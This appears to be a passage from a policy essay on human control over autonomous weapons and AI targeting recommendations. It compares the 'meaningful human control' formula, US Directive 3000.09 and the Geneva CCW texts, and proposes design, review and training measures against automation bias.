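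A software update can also turn a reviewed weapon into a substantially different one. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires new approval from senior officials if an autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ enough to take it outside what they approved before. This approval is in addition to the legal review.

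### Three formulas

Campaigners, the Pentagon and the Geneva negotiators each use a different phrase for the role people should play in using an autonomous weapon. The phrases sound alike but place duties on different people.

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the provision on weapons reviews, popularised "meaningful human control" in 2013. It would require people to understand a weapon well enough, and have enough time and power over it, for its use of force to be their decision. Supporters mainly want to oblige governments to ban weapons that fail this requirement. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asks for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack such control, but says the exact term matters less. Stop Killer Robots considers an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects a key part of control.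 Nobody has established how much understanding or time is enough, so two governments could accept the requirement and still disagree about whether the captain's drone meets it.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires the people who build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. A weapon that allows judgement can meet this requirement even if the people using it exercise none. A separate clause requires those people to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase about human judgement as ambiguous as it was in the directive's first version, from 2012. In June 2026 the White House ordered another update to the directive.

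Other parts of the directive are more exact:

- A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The controls must clearly indicate what the operator has to do and what the system will do, and provide a clear procedure for switching functions off.
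- Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them.

The main exemption from the senior approvals is for supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, where waiting for a person to approve each shot could be fatal.

The third formula comes from the Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair had moved the phrase from the section restating existing IHL to the section on obligations specific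 to autonomous weapons. The move makes what could have been read as a reminder of the law look like an additional duty.

Delegates may have dropped the words "context-appropriate" from the draft during the final negotiations. When the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the adopted report, he described a requirement for control and human judgement without that qualifier, and the Turkish delegate used the same terms. British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" since 2022, so at least one army will keep the idea even if the report does not. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, lists three different policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, which could complicate a joint operation.

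### The drone over the road

The captain would first have to establish whether the Geneva text covers her drone. On the last day of the group's session, In den Bosch recorded its understanding that this depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for. A weapon falls outside the text's characterisation if it attacks a specific group of targets that people have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and within it if people choose only a class of targets and the system decides which members of the class to attack. The captain's drone is inside because she told it to attack any military vehicle. It might have been outside if she had sent it after the very column her scouts saw.

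| | Meaningful human control | US Directive 3000.09 | Geneva expert group's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal by campaigners and some states | Binding within the US military | Agreed elements with no binding force |
| Before launch | The captain must understand what the drone is likely to hit | Officials must have approved the drone, and the captain must use it with appropriate care | The captain must be able to anticipate and limit the drone's effects as IHL requires |
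| During the two hours | On a strict reading, somebody must be able to assess and stop each attack | The drone must stay within the time and area she intended, but nobody has to watch it | Disputed: her judgement before launch may be enough |

Suppose that after 70 minutes a farmer drives his family down the road in an old army lorry. The drone classifies the lorry as a military vehicle and fires. On a strict reading of meaningful human control, the captain or an operator should have had the chance to notice the children in the back. Under the American directive, everyone may have done what was required if the testing was sound and the captain chose the area with reasonable care.

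The Geneva formula could either allow or rule out indirect human judgement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that delegations had to consider whether people can exercise judgement this way, "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". Türkiye essentially answered yes, saying that the text doesn't rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human being has already authorised.

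Limiting the types of target that autonomous weapons may attack would protect civilians more than any adjective describing human control. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to allow these weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are military only because of how people are using them at the time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to its normal route. A drone that still identified the bus as a target might attack it when it was full of commuters. Earlier drafts of the group's text included this restriction, but it had been removed by July 2026.

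Under this rule the captain could use her drone to attack tanks but not lorries. The drone might still misidentify a lorry as a tank. The rule would also make it much harder to attack an enemy who moves his troops in pickup trucks, which helps to explain why some armies resist it.

The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ban would not protect a tank's crew from a drone that is triggered by the tank itself.

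### Systems that only recommend

The American and Geneva formulas hardly apply to the analyst who has 20 seconds to approve a name on a screen. Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". If software picks the wrong house and a pilot bombs it, the directive's rules on testing and senior approval don't apply to the software. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI do apply. Under these, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but the principles don't require approval from three officials.

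The Geneva text concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage targets, and software that only recommends targets can't engage them. If the text is read with In den Bosch's emphasis on capability, it might also cover a network that could send a drone to a target by itself, even if an operator still approves each strike. States have not agreed on that reading, and a government could avoid it by keeping the software and the drone formally separate.

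Meaningful human control would fit the analyst's situation better, because she has the power to reject a name but lacks the time, and probably the understanding, to use it. However, its supporters mostly want a treaty on weapons, which would not change her situation.

In 2023 the United States launched a broader but non-binding political declaration on the military use of AI, which does cover recommendations. More than fifty states have since endorsed it, agreeing to train people who use military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This training won't help an analyst whose commander allows her only 20 seconds to review a recommendation.

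Existing IHL is stricter. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies whether the name came from an informer or from software. A commander who could easily have given the analyst ten minutes to check a name will struggle to argue that only 20 seconds was feasible. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 also requires a review of the software. The article covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and a program that ranks names is not obviously any of these.

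### The report of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Delegations commented on it the following week, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference. Austria's delegate said the result was well below Austria's expectations, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A few delegations had insisted on last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria still wanted to use the remaining text as the basis for a treaty.

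Russia welcomed the report but rejected that use of it. Russia said that IHL already applies in full, that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control is important for compliance with IHL but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take, which makes it hard to see how a state could violate the requirement.

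Türkiye attached a similar condition to its consent, saying that even where the text uses "must", it reflects only obligations that a state already has. Agreement on the report therefore shows less than it seems to, because states openly disagreed about whether its wording requires anything new.

Support for a treaty was growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later the total was above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the final report doesn't reflect all the progress made in the talks but is a sufficient basis for negotiations.

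### The Review Conference

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and finished before dawn on 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it open negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies partly on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

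Russia delayed the start of the talks by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed to spend five years discussing voluntary guidelines, according to NPR. Both governments had argued in March that existing law is enough, and Israel has long taken the same position. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, cites diplomats who said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks in November, while the American delegates looked for a compromise.

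Several European governments' positions are less clear. The same summary lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that opposed a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement, but it also describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. A government could hold both views if it were willing to join a treaty it didn't want to propose, but it is safer not to count these three as supporters.

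China was also reportedly open to a protocol, though that may commit it to little. In a 2022 paper to the expert group, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that can develop beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the description would not cover the captain's drone.

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The compromise gives the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It reminded states that a month earlier,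 in a General Assembly committee, 163 of them had supported a call to negotiate an instrument.

Both reactions are reasonable. The group had been discussing elements of a possible instrument, and now it has to write one. But the states that opposed a binding text in November can oppose it again in 2028. The CCW last banned a type of weapon in 1995, when it prohibited blinding lasers, and supporters of a treaty may eventually negotiate one outside it, as the states that banned cluster munitions did in 2008. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. The ICRC is meanwhile pressing for the provision the expert group left out. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

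### Limits set by the company that makes the software

While diplomats argued about a treaty, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to restrict the use of its product by contract. Its terms with the Pentagon ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He didn't oppose such weapons in principle, and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

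President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. That left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies. Both rulings were provisional, and neither decided how far a supplier may limit what an army does with its software.

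The Pentagon's argument was serious, because elected governments and their commanders answer for how a country fights and a company's executives do not. A company can also abandon its limits whenever it likes. But "any lawful use" is a weak safeguard when the law on autonomous weapons is so unsettled. OpenAI, a competitor, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute came to a head. It published a clause that bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires a design that allows appropriate human judgement but doesn't require a person to control each attack, so the captain's drone could comply with the clause.

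Amodei was content for the military to use Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, so an analyst could approve a name that Claude had helped to find without breaching the terms Anthropic was defending.

### What the public thinks

Ipsos polled people in 28 countries around the end of 2020 for the Stop Killer Robots campaign and found that 61 percent opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war, while 21 percent supported it. Two thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill. The figures may not describe opinion in 2026, because a campaign group commissioned the poll and respondents answered before drones came to dominate the fighting in Ukraine.

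This opposition also depends on what people think the alternative is. In an experiment published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when he told them the weapons would protect American soldiers. A government that wants such weapons can usually make that argument, and it is often true. Neither survey included a question about whether a strike is more acceptable if a person has approved it after looking at a screen for 20 seconds.

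## Design features that keep a person judging

Adding an approval button to a weapon doesn't help the person who presses it to understand the target or feel free to reject it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions that a system must also meet, tracking and tracing, which they adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their everyday actions.

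### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. Suppose a commander would hold fire if children were at the target. The system must report children when, and only when, they are there, and must change its behaviour accordingly.

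A program can have a good record and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Targeting software can make the same mistake. A program that flags men whose phones often contact fighters' phones may find many fighters, but it will also flag the man who repairs their motorcycles. To find out what the program is responding to, engineers would have to test it on shopkeepers, doctors and relatives who talk to fighters, and on fighters who leave their phones at home.

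Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it does and also understands that others may justifiably blame them for its effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, the condition is not met because neither has both kinds of understanding. In a targeting system, the officer responsible for the strikes would have to know what a score of 94 percent means, including whether it came from tests in a different city.

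An army could meet both conditions, tracking and tracing, while the analyst at the screen approves everything by reflex. The system may track the reasons of a commander or a legislator, and the person who understands it may work far from the screen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a weapon is under meaningful human control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. Tracking and tracing therefore help establish whether anyone is in charge of the whole system, but an army needs more specific design features to keep the analyst judging.

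Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, finds a gap in the tracking condition. The relevant reasons may not favour one action, even after someone has weighed them all. A person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't equal either. Judgements of proportionality can be like this, since reasonable commanders may disagree about whether four deaths are too many for an attack on a radio mast. Software that reduces such a case to one recommendation hides the choice from the person who should make it. A better display would show the expected deaths and military gain, and leave the conclusion to the commander.

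### Limits on target, area and time

A commander can judge in advance only a fairly small and familiar set of possible attacks. Limits on what an autonomous weapon may attack, where, and for how long keep that set small, which makes the weapon less likely to kill someone whose case nobody considered.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that can fire by itself at incoming missiles. Crews use its autonomous mode only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris is less likely to hurt anyone. This is evidence that armed forces can work with such limits, but we can infer little from it about how a weapon would perform in a city.

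A limit on target type works only if the weapon's sensors identify targets correctly, and in 2003 Patriot batteries mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Limits on area and time are more dependable because they require only the weapon's position and the time, though an enemy may interfere with satellite navigation. They can also greatly reduce the number of vehicles a weapon encounters. If 60 vehicles an hour use a road, a drone that searches it for two hours will encounter about 120 of them, while one that searches for ten minutes will encounter about ten. However, the shorter search would miss an enemy column that arrived in the eleventh minute.

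### What the operator sees, and when

Showing an analyst the call records, images and dates behind a score gives her something to assess, but a longer explanation won't necessarily make her more careful. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews research in which explanations sometimes made people more willing to accept bad advice. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the machine's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. Showing an analyst two conflicting dates side by side may therefore help her more than giving her a forty-page file.

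The operator also needs to know how uncertain a confidence score is. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that reports with 95 percent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That figure may mean very little in fog, or if the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool the sensor. Devitt suggests showing a range instead of a single number, along with information about the data behind it. This can slow people down because they dislike ambiguity, but Devitt cites research suggesting that practice with uncertain information helps them decide faster under pressure.

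Another approach is to hide the recommendation until the operator has recorded her own assessment. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think instead of accepting advice automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose. It reports that people relied less on bad advice when they had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. However, people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome, and too much interruption can make performance worse.

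According to *AI Watchdog*, committing to an answer before seeing the AI's reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in tasks that involve a single decision. But in the trial most like targeting, which concerned psychiatric assessments of whether someone was likely to become violent, three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants. The methods worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

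A targeting analyst also makes many decisions, and by her fiftieth name she may enter a quick guess just to reveal the machine's answer. Recording her assessment first is still worth trying, because it takes little effort when there is time to think, and it lets the army count how often she changes her mind after seeing the machine's answer. If she almost always adopts that answer, her supervisors will know that her approval adds very little.

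### Time and a second reviewer

A minimum review time stops a commander from demanding a decision every 20 seconds. It helps an analyst who would examine a target properly if she could, and one who has doubts but no time to act on them. It can't make an inattentive analyst look at the evidence. A cap on approvals per hour is more flexible, because an analyst can reject an obvious mistake in one minute and spend twenty on a difficult case. But with only a cap, she could approve the whole hour's quota in two minutes, so an army would probably need both.

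The evidence for these limits is indirect and comes mainly from research on interrupting automatic acceptance and on the mistakes people make when hurried. The staffing they require is easier to estimate. With a cap of six approvals an hour and eight-hour shifts, one reviewer can approve at most 48 targets a day. Approving 200 a day would take five reviewers, or nine if two people have to approve each target.

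Having people approve more of a machine's actions doesn't always give them more control. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with robot dogs. Several thought human control was important but didn't want to exercise it by approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The trial was very small and the robots were unarmed, but it supports asking people to make a few important decisions and keeping them informed in between.

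A second reviewer helps only if she works independently. In a simulated flying task reported in 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction from the automation. By contrast, many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second finds some cancers that the first missed. To get that benefit in targeting, the second reviewer should see the evidence without the first reviewer's answer or the machine's score. If the two disagree, the attack should wait until a more senior officer has looked at the case.

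### The power to stop an attack

An abort mechanism lets a person who notices a mistake act on it. Operators of laser-guided missiles already have a version of this. If someone walks into view after launch, the operator can move the laser spot to steer the missile into empty ground. The operator needs a live picture and a few seconds of remaining flight to do this, but an enemy can jam the link or use its signal to locate the operator.

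An army also has to decide what the weapon does if the link to its operator fails. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a drone that normally confirms a target through its own camera, a human operator and separate intelligence. If it loses contact and has only the camera, the evidence may no longer justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. Withdrawing is safer for civilians, but it lets an enemy defeat the drone by jamming it, which is one reason armies want drones that finish an attack by themselves.

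A protected right to query or refuse would let an analyst ask for the basis of a recommendation, or decline to approve it, without losing her post for doing so in good faith. The best evidence that such permission matters comes from the Belgian cadets who refused orders after researchers had told them they could. But a written right will mean little if officers who use it stop getting promoted.

Some soldiers might use this right to avoid unpleasant work, and a commander may need a quick answer. The army could therefore let the commander pass the case to another reviewer, provided the first reviewer's objection goes with it. Otherwise the commander could keep asking reviewers until one approved the target.

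Most logs record who pressed which button and when. A more useful log would also include the operator's reason and a link to the record she relied on. Having to record these makes it harder for her to treat the killing as the machine's decision or her commander's. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among people who knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance.

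Logging the reasons for each decision takes time, and people soon start pasting the same sentence into every entry. Devitt warns that serious decisions can turn into a "box ticking ritual". A log that records only the operator's actions can also create a moral crumple zone. It should also show how long her commander gave her to decide, what was on her screen, and which of her requests for more information he turned down.

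### Deciding beforehand

Nobody can review each shot when a ship is defending itself against several missiles at once, so a person has to decide beforehand what the system may do. Devitt's advance control directive is a formal way of recording such decisions. Its proposed contents include:

- what the weapon can do, and its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it works
- the missions it may carry out, and the legal rules that apply
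- the commander's goals and how much risk he accepts
- who answers for the manufacturer's design and who for the commander's instructions
- safety procedures, the recovery of damaged weapons, and records for a later review.

Devitt describes a war-game tool for the exercises that precede a directive. The tool delays messages and corrupts sensor readings, which could let a commander see how a weapon behaves when its information is bad. The directive mainly addresses the problems of a commander who has never thought about what the weapon might do and one who later disowns what it did.

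The medical precedent is less encouraging than it first appears. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter to patients. Illnesses change quickly, and discussing every combination of diagnosis and treatment beforehand is very hard. She answers that designers can limit what a weapon does, and that a weapon won't change its mind about the agreement. She is right about limits, but a weapon's constancy doesn't help if circumstances have changed. Her uncontroversial examples, such as robots that search a tunnel for trapped miners, also involve situations much more predictable than a battle in a town.

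Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise when it does. Before a surveillance flight, for instance, a commander might protect civilians' privacy by forbidding the drone to fly low over them. Or an operator could watch the flight and take over when civilians appear. The commander has more time to think, but the operator knows more about the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and leaving room for last-minute changes.

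They also want machines to carry out moral decisions but not make them, and admit that the boundary is unclear. A guided torpedo fired at a particular ship carries out a decision. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound leaves more undecided. An unmanned vessel told to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat has to make much of the decision itself.

### When circumstances change

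Devitt compares a weapon with an arrow. An expert archer waits for a lull in the wind, so if a sudden gust still carries her arrow off course, people usually treat this as bad luck, because she took all the care she could. That excuse is reasonable for an arrow that is in the air for a few seconds, but not for a drone that circles for two hours, because anyone who launches one should expect the traffic below to change.

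A person's earlier judgement can still count after circumstances change if they foresaw that kind of change, decided how the weapon should respond, and gave it a reliable way to detect the change. Suppose a child walks into the target building after a missile is launched. If the commander had set the missile to abort when anyone entered, and its sensors work, the abort carries out her decision.

Devitt also considers a weapon that calculates which corner of the building to hit so that fewer people die. That choice is harder to attribute to the commander than an abort, which only withdraws permission for an attack. Moving the strike endangers people near the other corner, whom she may never have considered. The change might save lives, and she might be right to allow it, but she would be authorising the software to choose among victims.

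The judgement a person makes when she gives a drone its instructions doesn't cover situations she never thought of, such as a farmer driving his family in an old army lorry. The soldiers in van Diggelen and colleagues' study said that missions seldom go entirely to plan. They thought it might be possible to prepare instructions for likely deviations, but nobody can list every deviation. Programming the drone to stop or contact a person when it encounters something outside its instructions only partly solves the problem, because it may be unable to distinguish the lorry from the vehicles it is supposed to attack.

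Davidovic suggests that the acceptable distance between a human judgement and its outcome should depend on why the judgement is required. A directive that a commander signed last week may be enough if the purpose is to have someone who answers for the attack. But even a carefully written directive isn't enough if the purpose is for someone to consider the particular person who is about to die.

### Redesigning an approval screen

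Consider again the operator who approved a strike on a schoolteacher because his second-hand phone had belonged to a fighter. Her screen showed his name, a score of 94 percent and a confirm button. A better screen might include these changes:

| Change | What the operator can now know or do |
|---|---|
| Phone records come first, with the score hidden | See that calls to fighters ended in March and calls to a school began in April |
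| Evidence against the attack appears beside the evidence for it | See a school timetable with the man's name on it |
| She enters "fighter", "civilian" or "unclear" before the score appears | Form her own view before the machine's answer influences it |
| The score appears as a range, with results from past checks | Learn how often people with similar scores were civilians |
| The other residents are listed, with the date of that information | Consider who else may die, and notice if the estimate is old |
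| "Approve", "reject", "get more information" and "refer to a lawyer" replace "confirm" | Ask for an hour of drone video instead of guessing |
| Approval requires a short reason linked to a record | Explain the decision later, and notice if she has no reason to give |
| A stop button works until the weapon can no longer be diverted | Call off the attack if a child arrives |

In this case, the phone records and the timetable would probably help the most. Comparing two dates takes a few seconds, and explanations were useful in the five studies when they allowed this kind of easy check. The other changes matter more when the file doesn't contain such an obvious clue.

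The redesign works only if someone has looked for evidence that the man was a civilian. If the software collects only signs that people are fighters, the column of evidence against an attack will be empty, and the operator may take that as confirmation that he is a fighter. The screen should therefore show which sources the software searched and let her open the whole file. Her commander would also have to give her more than 20 seconds, since changing the screen can't give her more time.

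### Training people to refuse

Even with a legal right to refuse, a soldier will find it hard to refuse an impatient colonel for the first time. Some of Milgram's participants seem to have continued because they dreaded confronting the experimenter, and practice might make such confrontations easier. Airlines train junior crew members to challenge a captain, partly because of crashes in which a co-pilot noticed the danger but didn't insist. An army could do the same by including a doubtful target in an exercise and having the analyst object aloud to a real superior. The superior would also have to practise asking for the analyst's reasons and pausing the attack.

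Exercises should include unpleasant but lawful orders, so that soldiers learn to distinguish these from unlawful ones. Otherwise they may learn to refuse whenever something feels wrong. It is uncertain how well such practice would carry over to combat, where refusing may anger comrades under fire. Training about automation has a somewhat better record. In Skitka and colleagues' study of flight crews, it made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation. It didn't help them notice problems the automation had failed to report, so an analyst with similar training might still miss a family the software hadn't detected.

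Commanders also influence judgement by what they measure. If an analyst's superiors praise her for approving 60 targets in a shift, each target she stops to question lowers her score. They could instead measure the share of errors she catches. Airports do this with baggage screeners, inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. An army could put the files of known civilians into an analyst's queue. If she rejects 8 out of 20, her supervisors know that she misses more than half of such mistakes, which they can't learn from the number of targets she approves.

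The test should also include files of known fighters, because an analyst could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everyone. Regular test cases also help because people searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. But a test file that ended up on the real target list could get a civilian killed. Engineers would have to make it impossible for an approved test case to reach anyone who can launch a weapon.

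### The cost of delay

Commanders may object that this checking leads to more deaths, because a fighter who escapes can kill people later. Suppose a list of 100 names includes 10 civilians, and a longer review identifies five of them. If each mistaken strike would have killed the civilian and three relatives, the review saves 20 people. If the review also lets five fighters escape for a time, they would have to kill more than four people each, on average, before it led to more deaths than it prevented. This calculation leaves out any relatives who would have died in strikes on the five fighters.

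The numbers are invented, and in a real war the result could be the opposite. An army that objects to delay should at least know how many errors its reviews catch and how many fighters escape because of the delay. It should also give less urgent attacks longer reviews, and reserve decisions made within seconds for cases such as a rocket crew preparing to fire.

An adversary that accepts none of these limits will be able to attack more targets, including some valid ones. Other parties are still bound by IHL, but their commanders also have to worry about losing. A commander can make up much of the difference in the number of attacks by adding reviewers who work in parallel, and can rely on limits set beforehand when nobody has time to review a shot. Careful checks also protect the commander's own side, as the Patriot crews' mistakes showed. But when a single target will be gone in a minute,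 or the enemy has jammed every link to a drone, an army that insists on human judgement will sometimes have to let a lawful target go.
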